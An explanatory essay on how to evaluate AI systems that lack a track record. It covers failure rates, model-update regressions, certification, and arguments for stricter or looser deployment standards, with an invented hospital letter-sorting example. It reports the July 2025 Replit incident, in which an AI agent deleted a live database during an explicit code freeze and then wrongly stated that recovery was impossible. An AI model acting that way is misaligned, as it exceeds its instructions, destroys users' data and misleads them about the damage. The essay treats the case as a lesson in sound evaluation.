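# Evaluating AI systems before they have a long track record

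## What is missing when an AI system has no track record

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how well it does it and how often it goes wrong. Organisations evaluate a system before buying it, connecting it to live data or letting it act without a person checking each result. With older technology, much of the evidence comes from use. An airline choosing an engine can ask how many hours other airlines have flown it and how often it shut down in flight. The buyer of a new AI system often has no such record to consult, because the system is a few months old or its supplier replaced the main component last month.

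Without a track record, people have to rely on testing before use, which is an imperfect substitute. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites a finding from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, that evaluations often fail to predict how a system performs in the real world. Sometimes the test scores are too high, or the test setting differs too much from the place of use.

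### What a track record contains

A track record shows how a system performed in real use, with its failures counted against the amount of use. A failure is an outcome or action that someone has defined in advance as unacceptable, whether or not the system completed its task. The amount of use may be measured in hours, miles or demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. Dividing failures by use gives an estimate of the failure rate under the operating conditions at the time, meaning the users, inputs, tools, permissions and supervision. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly requires a reliability claim to have a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

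Of these, the amount of use is the easiest to leave out, and its omission is the most misleading. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. The mileages below are calculated from their counts and rates.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven (approximate) | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
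|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many as Waymo, but seven times the rate per mile. Knowing the mileage also makes it possible to track change over time. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while the apparent fall in Waymo's was too small to distinguish from chance. These figures don't settle whose cars drove most safely, because the companies may have driven different routes and a disengagement is not a crash. The count also leaves out any dangerous driving where nobody took over.

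*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. Divyanshu Kumar and colleagues, who compiled it, warn that its counts depend on who publishes reports. The largest share of records comes from one research site, suppliers with mature disclosure programmes are more visible, and hardly anyone reports a safeguard that worked. A supplier with no entries may have a safe product, have few customers or rarely disclose failures.

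Some researchers try to fill in the missing usage figures afterwards. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that compares the number of incidents involving self-driving cars with the miles they drove in California. No such log exists for deepfakes, so the model estimates use from the number of people who bookmarked the main open-source tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This is better than having no estimate, but bookmarks are a weak proxy for use.

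### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a system can do a task, which a demonstration establishes. Reliability is how often it will do the task acceptably, under stated conditions, when people depend on it. Measuring reliability requires many uses of the system and a definition of failure that covers what the system did while doing the task.

AI researchers usually measure the average success rate over a set of tasks, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that this average hides a lot. Suppose two agents have the same average because each fails one task in ten. If the first always fails on the same kind of task, its owner can give those tasks to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If the second fails at random, somebody has to check everything. The average also counts a badly formatted answer the same as a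 deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results and how much harm its failures do. Across the 15 models they tested, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

One example is the deletion of a live database in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where customers describe an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an application with it. He had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more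 than 1,196 company profiles. The agent's replies also wrongly stated that recovery was impossible; Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The harm was smaller than the headlines suggested because the application was a demonstration, as heise online reported in *Artificial intelligence*, based on Lemkin's own account.

SaaStr had good evidence of capability, namely nine days of working software. What it lacked was evidence about the conditions in which the agent worked:

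- **Permissions.** SaaStr had assumed that the preview and live versions used separate databases. They shared one, so any mistake made while testing was also a mistake in the live data.
- **The freeze.** It existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Nothing in the platform enforced it, and SaaStr had no record of how often the agent obeyed such instructions.
- **Recovery.** Nobody had first deleted something harmless and restored it, so when the agent's output ruled out recovery, Lemkin had no independent knowledge to set against it.

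Very little of this required years of use. An afternoon of testing with dummy records would have shown that Replit's agent could delete live data, but not how often it would. The incident also shows only that the failure was possible. Estimating its rate would require the number of sessions in which the agent had the same access. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" at empty query results is weak evidence too, because a model generated it when asked for a reason, and the same agent had just been wrong about the backups.

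### How a system loses its record

Within days, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the customer publishes, but only after the customer approves them. The system that failed in July 2025 is therefore no longer on sale, and neither the deletion nor the sessions that went well before the change can fairly be counted in the record of today's product.

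AI products change constantly. A typical one consists of a language model, a prompt (the standing instructions that the supplier or the customer gives the model), some tools, and often a store of documents that the model can search. A change to any of these can change what the whole system does. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, the technician follows it, and the repair is wrong even though no single component broke down. They argue that evidence about such a system is valid only while its conditions stay materially the same.

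Replacing a model with a newer one can change results in ways that the newer model's general reputation would not have predicted. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. When they replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with the newer GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one test collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a different set of instructions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

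A better average can also hide losses. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but Yu and colleagues found that it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) call such cases negative flips and study them in updates of small, openly available models. The older versions solved between 121 and 296 of 500 short programming problems, and the newer versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that would predict the flips, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none worked best for every task and every update. Larger models may flip less often, but an organisation that has built its checks around the old version's weaknesses cannot assume that the new version has the same ones.

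An AI product can get worse without any change to its model, and even its developer may need users to notice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a case from spring 2026 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code, its coding agent, got worse for some users after three changes to the product around the model. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and then introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April, it added a line to the prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in that line, but after users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

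A customer may not learn that something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small trial in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the supplier. One changed result is weak evidence for that, since language models can also vary from run to run, but the customer cannot easily tell the two explanations apart.

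The number of years a product has been on sale is a poor guide to its maturity. If a supplier has sold a system since 2022 but replaced its model last month, the customer has one month of evidence about whatever depends on the model. The customer can still use the earlier record to learn which failures to look for and whether the supplier reports and repairs them, but not to determine the current failure rate.

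### Evaluation, assurance and certification

When the record is short, buyers rely on tests and on other people's statements about tests, and sales material tends to blur the terms for the two. Evaluation produces evidence, such as a benchmark score or a count of the letters a system sorted wrongly in a trial. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the purpose of testing and evaluation as providing evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while minimising negative effects.

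Assurance is wider than evaluation. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. The developer, the organisation that uses the system or an outside firm can do this work. They produce a justified case for trusting the system in a particular use, and evaluation results are part of that case.

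Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or its maker meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such statements, reserves the word for statements by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A supplier's statement about its own product is a "declaration", and tests by a consultant whom the supplier controls still count as the supplier's own. A certificate has a stated scope and carries no legal guarantee in itself, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. A buyer also needs to know what the standard requires, because a certificate for how a company manages its AI projects may contain no failure rate for anything the company sells.

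### An invented example: sorting referral letters

In this invented example, a hospital receives 40,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. Staff read each letter and mark it urgent or routine. A supplier offers an AI system to do the sorting.

Of the 40,000 letters a year, 2,000 (5%) are urgent. Staff currently miss 2% of these, so 40 patients a year who need to be seen quickly join the routine queue. Each letter counts as one demand, and the most serious failure is marking an urgent letter as routine.

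In this invented example, the 40 missed letters are 2% of the urgent letters but only 0.1% of all letters, and a supplier could truthfully report its system's misses either way. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that marked every letter routine would be right 95% of the time and would miss all 2,000 urgent patients. A first week without a miss wouldn't tell the hospital much either. About 38 urgent letters arrive in an average week, and at the staff's 2% miss rate, fewer than one of them would be missed on average. A system no better than the staff, or even somewhat worse, might therefore have a week without a miss.

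The hospital's staff have a track record, but the system does not. The hospital must first decide whether that difference calls for a stricter or looser standard. It then has to write down what the system must do and how often it may fail, and calculate how many letters it must test to support a claim that the system meets those requirements. Next, it chooses benchmarks and interprets their scores, runs the same letters repeatedly and under changed conditions, and searches for rare and serious failures. Independent assessors can examine what the hospital cannot. The hospital uses all this evidence to decide whether the system is fit for the intended use. If it is, the hospital expands that use in stages and retests the system when it changes, gradually building the missing track record.

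## Should a new system meet a stricter or a looser standard?

People who want a new AI system to meet a stricter standard than a proven one may want it to fail less often, or they may want to be surer of how often it fails, see more kinds of evidence, or limit it to a smaller job. The table applies each demand to the hospital's referral letters, using invented numbers.

| Demand | Looser version | Stricter version |
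|---|---|---|
| Permitted failure rate | The system may miss 2% of urgent letters, as the staff do | It may miss 1% |
| Confidence (here, a degree of belief) | The hospital thinks it more likely than not that the system meets the limit | The hospital is 95% sure |
| Kinds of evidence | The supplier's test results | The supplier's results, a trial on the hospital's own letters and an outside review |
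| Limits on use | The system sorts every letter alone | It sorts letters for two departments, and a person reads every letter it marks routine |

A person can accept one of these demands and reject another. A consultant might accept the staff's 2% error rate but insist on being 95% sure that the system meets it. A salesman might promise a stricter rate of 0.1% but offer no evidence for it. A manager might accept thin evidence as long as somebody reads every letter marked routine, because that limit prevents most of the harm if the evidence is wrong.

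The first two demands also conflict. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, consider a reliability claim together with the confidence in it, because the same test results give less confidence in a stronger claim. If the hospital lowers the permitted miss rate but keeps the same testing budget, it will be less sure that the system meets the new limit.

The lack of a track record mainly gives the hospital a reason to doubt the supplier's figure. It doesn't by itself give patients a claim to a lower miss rate, because a patient whose urgent letter is missed is harmed just as much whether the system is a month or ten years old. Anyone who wants the new system to miss fewer letters than the old one therefore needs a further argument.

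### Reasons for a stricter standard

Testers mostly find the failures they thought to look for. A new system may have others, which a run of good results can hide. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth ended in an explosion in 1986. This is a reason to want more kinds of evidence. A lower permitted failure rate would not have helped, because nine launches without a disaster would have seemed to meet it too.

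A system can also do well on average while its failures fall on one group. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, gives a deliberately extreme example. Suppose all American cars drove themselves and road deaths fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed was a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that result, despite the better average. Koopman concludes that beating human drivers on average is one condition among several, and that doing well on one can't make up for failing another. In the invented hospital example, a system that misses 40 urgent letters a year, the same number as the staff, would be much harder to defend if all 40 concerned children.

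Copies of an AI system also share their faults, so a fault in a letter-sorting system affects every hospital that bought it, whereas a careless clerk affects only the letters on one desk. Koopman imagines a city whose self-driving cars all drive as well as an average 18-year-old. Each car would drive as some licensed drivers already do, but the roads could become more dangerous, because most drivers today are older and safer, and often compensate for young drivers' mistakes.

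Some decisions are also hard to reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is harmful. People can learn by doing, which means using it more, or by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. If a large rollout can't be undone, going slowly preserves the option to stop if evidence of harm emerges. Economists call the worth of that option its option value. But if the technology turns out to be good, people forgo some of its benefits in the meantime.

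A company deciding how fast to expand an AI system may not weigh the risks and benefits as the public would. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology whose risks society learns about over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. In their model, firms that don't bear all the damage don't adopt the technology at the best pace. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they found taxes alone ineffective and suggested combining a tax with rules that restrict the technology to low-risk sectors.

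Koh and Sanguanmoo arrive at a different limit on use. They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and cares less about losses, or more about gains, than society does. In their model, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the firm privately learns. The theorem assumes a simplified world in which the regulator can see how widely the firm has spread the technology and can enforce the cap, so it doesn't establish what the cap should be in practice. Both models support limits on how widely and quickly people use a new product, but neither gives a reason to demand a lower failure rate from it.

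### Reasons for a looser standard

Delaying a better system also harms people. In the invented example, the staff miss 40 urgent letters a year. If the new system would miss 20, each extra year of testing leaves 20 more patients in the wrong queue. These patients are easy to overlook because nobody will know which of the 40 letters the system would have caught.

Some facts about a system also emerge only when people use it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models this over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Full adoption brings a benefit in each period, but if the technology is harmful, it also brings damage larger than the benefit. The chance of discovering the harm during the first period equals adoption in that period as a fraction of full adoption, so discovery is impossible without use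 and certain under full adoption.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the damage is 4, and a gain in the second period is worth 0.9 of the same gain now. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below one in four. If the chance is 35%, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period (1 minus 35% of 4). But there is a 65% chance that the technology proves harmless and brings a second-period benefit worth 0.9, which adds 0.585 on average. The total is an expected gain of about 0.19, so adoption is worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss, because it reveals whether the technology is harmful.

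This result depends on being able to stop using the technology. If adoption is irreversible, a harmful technology keeps doing damage in the second period, and with the same numbers, the planner in Gans's model should adopt none of it. At a 20% chance of harm, adoption produces an average gain even in the first period, but irreversibility still makes it better to start with partial adoption.

Gans reaches the opposite advice from Acemoglu and Lensman largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge of the risks arrives with time, whether or not anyone adopts the technology, while Gans assumes that it arrives only with use. Both assumptions are partly right for the referral letters. The hospital can measure the miss rate at no risk to patients by running the system on real letters while staff still make every decision. But it can't learn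 from this whether staff would stop reading carefully once they relied on the system. The model's assumption that an absence of reported harm is good news is also doubtful here, because months may pass before anyone traces a patient's late diagnosis to a letter in the wrong pile.

The remaining argument for leniency is that hardly anyone tests existing human practice this way. The United States licenses 18-year-olds to drive without proof that they crash as rarely as the average driver. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the human crash rate is hard to determine because it varies with so many factors. A hospital that has never counted its own misses has no basis for calling a supplier's 2% miss rate too high.

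That objection is fair when machines are held to a lower failure rate than people, but weaker when the demand is only for more evidence about them. A new clerk also arrives without a record in the job, but the hospital has watched many clerks learn it, knows roughly which mistakes they make, and can expect that one clerk's mistakes won't be repeated by the others. The hospital has no such knowledge of a system whose model the supplier replaced last month.

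### RAND's comparison of early and late release

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by the American research organisation RAND, estimated the harm from waiting for safer self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they compared the policies across 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much more people drove, and whether ordinary cars became safer too.

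Early release saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in the short term in most of them. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and forty years after their release they account for 80% of the miles Americans drive. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives.

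The 10% is an assumption. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the user supplies the cars' initial safety, their later improvement and the pace of adoption, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Nobody knows the initial safety of a car with no track record.

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. As a rough calculation, suppose self-driving cars had done a tenth of that year's driving, which would otherwise have accounted for 3,700 deaths. Cars that were 10% safer would have prevented 370 of those deaths, and cars that were 10% more dangerous would have added 370. With that much driving, a year's deaths would probably show which kind of car it was, but nobody could tell before release. Another RAND study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that demonstrating a car's safety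 by test-driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which could occupy existing fleets for decades or centuries.

A regulator can't simply apply the rule "release at 10% safer", because, as RAND acknowledges, there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) had already drawn the lenient conclusion that regulators would need other ways to estimate safety, that wide deployment would be the real test, and that overly strict standards might prevent that deployment. But for the same reasons, a company could release a car that is worse than human drivers while sincerely believing it is better.

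A mistake about the cars' initial safety might matter less than it seems, at least to the totals for 2070. Few people own the cars in the early years, and most of the 1.1 million lives saved come from decades in which the cars are far safer than human drivers. A car that started slightly worse than human drivers and then improved just as fast might still save lives overall. The case for early release thus rests mainly on the improvement, which is another input. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the study's reason for expecting release to matter, which is that large safety gains may take a long time and be difficult to achieve before deployment. If developers could make most of those gains in simulation or with small test fleets, waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

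For other AI systems, the link between use and improvement may be even weaker. Sorting the hospital's letters will improve the system only if somebody finds and reports the misses and the supplier acts on the reports. An update can also make a system worse, as the changes to Claude Code did in spring 2026.

The two researchers ended the study by suggesting a middle ground between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", rather than the most permissive rule. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. Still, a strict standard leads to deaths that a looser one would prevent, and its supporters should estimate how many. The researchers put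 the long-term number at more than half a million in many cases, but every such figure depends on the inputs they assumed.

### Setting a target that nobody can verify

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before anyone tried to sell a self-driving car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Koopman on the mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that a paper on the mileage problem cited neither of its two predecessors in aerospace. These were a paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, submitted in 1990.

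Littlewood and Strigini were responding to a requirement that some safety-critical aircraft equipment fail less than once in a billion hours. One machine would have to run continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. DO-178B, the document that codified how the industry approved such software, did not require anyone to demonstrate the figure. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased its position as saying that the industry required a very low failure probability, recognised that nobody could prove it in practice, and so accepted another, insufficient method of certification. They admit that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

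Littlewood and Strigini object to standards that set a strict failure rate without requiring strong confidence that the system meets it. The weaker proof usually consists of showing that the makers followed good practice, such as writing detailed requirements, reviewing the code and running the prescribed tests. Good practice probably makes software better, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much better. Even users of a leading safety standard did not agree on what failure rate its recommended practices justify. The billion-hour figure is therefore the engineers' target, though people may easily mistake it for the rate they achieved.

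Littlewood and Strigini leave three honest options when the evidence can't show that a system meets its target. An organisation can deploy the system and state that it has only limited confidence that the target is met, decline to deploy it, or openly set a looser target, at least for the early part of the system's life, and defend that target as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. In the invented hospital example, suppose the board wants a miss rate of 0.1% but its tests can support only 2%. The hospital could use the system and tell the family doctors how unsure it is about the 0.1%. It could keep using its staff instead. Or it could announce that for the first year it will accept 2%, the rate at which its staff already miss letters. It shouldn't write 0.1% in the contract and accept a certificate of good management as proof.

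Twenty years later, they found that requirements had instead become stricter, and that the ability to verify them had not kept pace. The computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability no worse than one in ten million demands. For a proposed new reactor, the figure was one in a billion, a hundred times stricter.

Some practitioners responded by rejecting probabilities for design faults altogether, calling them a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, and wanted better engineering practices instead. Others agreed that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but took this as a defence of DO-178B because no better method was available. Littlewood and Strigini answer that neither group can settle which practices give better assurance without asking which lead to fewer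 accidents, and that is a question about probabilities. This seems right, though it doesn't show that the aircraft were unsafe. The software may have been as good as the target required, but the complaint is that nobody had grounds to say so in advance.

They also reject the claim, which others had attributed to them, that what anyone can demonstrate has one fixed limit. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. A referral sorter with a 2% target is far easier to check than an aircraft control system, so the hospital cannot justify copying aviation's compromise.

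### Acting without past data

People are having the same argument about AI as a whole, where some of the feared harms have never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on a probability of human extinction from AI that nobody can justify. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past events and no established theory from which to calculate its probability.

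That leaves the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A forecaster's track record can't settle whom to believe either, because a forecaster could overstate every rare danger many times over and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

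They conclude from this that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. They still favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

Casper and colleagues name Narayanan and Kapoor among a varied group of people calling for "evidence-based AI policy", along with Gavin Newsom, the California governor, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is lopsided because companies choose what to disclose, harms that are easy to measure get more study, and much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for evidence that nobody has a reason to produce. They compare the demand for more proof with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison is a good reason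 to ask who benefits from delay, but it can't show that any particular request for evidence is unreasonable.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a rule on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced systems, commissioning outside risk assessments, monitoring systems after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

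Framed this way, the dispute is smaller than the two sides' rhetoric suggests. A duty to report incidents is useful whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or practically zero, so it should pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Reporting takes work, and Casper and colleagues may be too quick to treat that work as negligible, especially for a small firm. But the duty requires more kinds of evidence without lowering the permitted failure rate or delaying products.

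The main dispute is over restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident in it when they think so little of other people's forecasts. This kind of uncertainty weakens the case for a restriction, but it doesn't justify going without one. The side with the burden of proof will usually lose, so much of the argument is about which side should have it.

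In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish imperfect safety rules early and revise them often, as they do with their products. He takes this middle position because halting AI until risk management matures, or postponing risk management until the science is settled, could mean waiting decades. His model is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises specific protections if its tests show that a system has reached a given dangerous capability. Governments could require companies to publish such rules and have outsiders audit them, while leaving the details open.

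Karnofsky acknowledges that legislatures can't revise laws as easily as companies revise web pages, and that few companies had publicly updated their commitments when he wrote. Releasing a rough first version is sound only if a second version follows. A company can also weaken its rules when it revises them, which is a good reason to have the auditors. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

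The hospital's problem is milder than the one these writers discuss, because misplaced letters are common enough to count and other hospitals' experience is a reasonable comparison. A rule that the hospital must log every decision, keep the letters and investigate every late diagnosis would be a small burden and would start to create the record it lacks.

### Two systems with the same expected failure rate

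Should the hospital prefer a system it knows well to an uncertain one that is just as good on average? In this invented example, years of use have shown that system A misses 2% of urgent letters. System B is new, and the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that it misses only 1% and a 20% chance that it misses 6%, so its expected miss rate is also 2%. With 2,000 urgent letters a year, A misses 40. B misses either 20 or 120, which also gives an expected 40.

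If every miss does the same harm and the hospital must choose once, for one year, it has no reason to prefer either system, because the uncertainty about B doesn't change the expected number of patients harmed. A reason to favor or avoid B would have to come from some other fact about the situation.

One such fact is whether the hospital can switch systems later. Suppose it uses B for a year, finds out which kind of system it has, and switches to A if B is the bad kind. The expected number of misses in the second year is then 24 (an 80% chance of 20 and a 20% chance of 40), compared with 40 for a hospital that stayed with A. The uncertainty counts in B's favour here because the hospital keeps B only if it is the good kind.

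A trial on a tenth of a year's letters would nearly always be enough to tell the good version of B from the bad one. It would include about 200 urgent letters, of which the good version would miss about 2 and the bad version about 12. Staff would need to read the letters too, both to find the ones B missed and to protect patients during the trial. A small trial is enough here because the two miss rates are far apart. Telling a 2% miss rate from a 1.8% one would take many more letters.

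Now suppose that adopting B means dismissing the staff and ending the contract for A, so that the hospital can't go back. B's expected misses stay at 40 in every later year, which is no worse than A, but the hospital loses the chance to get down to 24. It should therefore learn more about B before adopting it, even if the delay has drawbacks.

If harm rises steeply with the number of misses, B is worse than A even for a single year. Suppose the hospital's clinics can find and treat up to 60 late patients a year without much trouble, but each miss beyond 60 causes three times as much harm because the clinics are overwhelmed. System A, with 40 misses, causes 40 units of harm. The good version of B causes 20. The bad version causes 240, with 60 from the first 60 patients and 180 from the next 60. The weighted average for B is 64. Although B's expected miss rate is the same as A's, the hospital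 has a good reason to prefer A, or to limit B to a share of the letters small enough that even the bad version couldn't overwhelm the clinics.

Shared faults matter mainly because they can push harm into that steep range. If 100 such hospitals each bought a different new system with B's odds, about 20 would get a bad one and the total would probably be near 4,000 misses a year. If all 100 bought the same system, the total would be either 2,000 or 12,000. The average is 4,000 in both cases, but a health service that could cope with 4,000 patients treated late might not cope with 12,000.

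When 100 hospitals use identical copies of a system, a trial in one is informative for the other 99, as long as their letters and working methods are similar. This is a reason to start in one hospital while the rest wait for its results. That hospital could hold the new system to the same miss rate it would accept from any other system, but meanwhile require more evidence and allow it less freedom.

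## Stating what the system must do and how often it may fail

A supplier might tell the hospital that its product sorts letters safely and accurately. The hospital can't test that claim because nobody has said what result would prove it wrong. A testable claim includes what the system does, the conditions it operates in, how severe each kind of failure is, how often failures of each severity may occur, and how confident the hospital needs to be that the system stays within those limits.

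### Starting from the objective

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework for comment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation using the framework builds its own assessment in four stages, rather than applying a standard list of tests that every AI system must pass. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

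In the first stage, the organisation writes down its objectives, then chooses what to measure and arranges the evaluation around them. The hospital managers' objective is for urgent patients to see a specialist in time while staff spend fewer hours sorting letters. Using AI to sort the letters is a means to that objective, though the managers might start with it. Working from the objective leads them to measure things that an accuracy score leaves out, such as how long urgent letters wait, how many routine patients take up places in urgent clinics, and how much time staff spend checking the system.

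Marks, who advises companies on risk, has seen organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the hospital judged the system only by how many urgent letters it missed, the supplier could get a perfect result by marking every letter urgent, so the claim also needs a limit on false alarms.

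### The function and the operating conditions

British hospitals use DERM, an AI system that examines photographs of skin lesions, to sort urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, a job much like the invented one. A committee of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, reviewed the evidence for DERM in 2025. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were unsuitable for it, for example because hair covered them or they were on a palm, sole or nail. People with black skin made up 0% of participants in one study and 1% in another, so the committee wanted a health professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin until more data existed.

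These conditions also reduce the amount of relevant evidence. The manufacturer had data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had a final diagnosis to compare with its result.

The claim must also cover what happens to cases the system can't handle. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but the hospital should cap the share of letters the system may pass to staff, because a supplier could otherwise avoid every failure by passing on every letter.

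Rates need a suitable unit too. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand for one that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. For an airline's booking system, the share of time it is available may matter most. Flight-control equipment runs continuously, but its dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more useful than a rate per hour. The hospital should count misses per urgent letter rather than per letter received.

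### Listing how each part can fail

Before setting any rates, the hospital needs a list of possible failures. Reliability engineers produce one through failure modes and effects analysis. For each part of a system, they write down how it can fail, what would happen as a result, how somebody would notice, and what would prevent or limit the harm.

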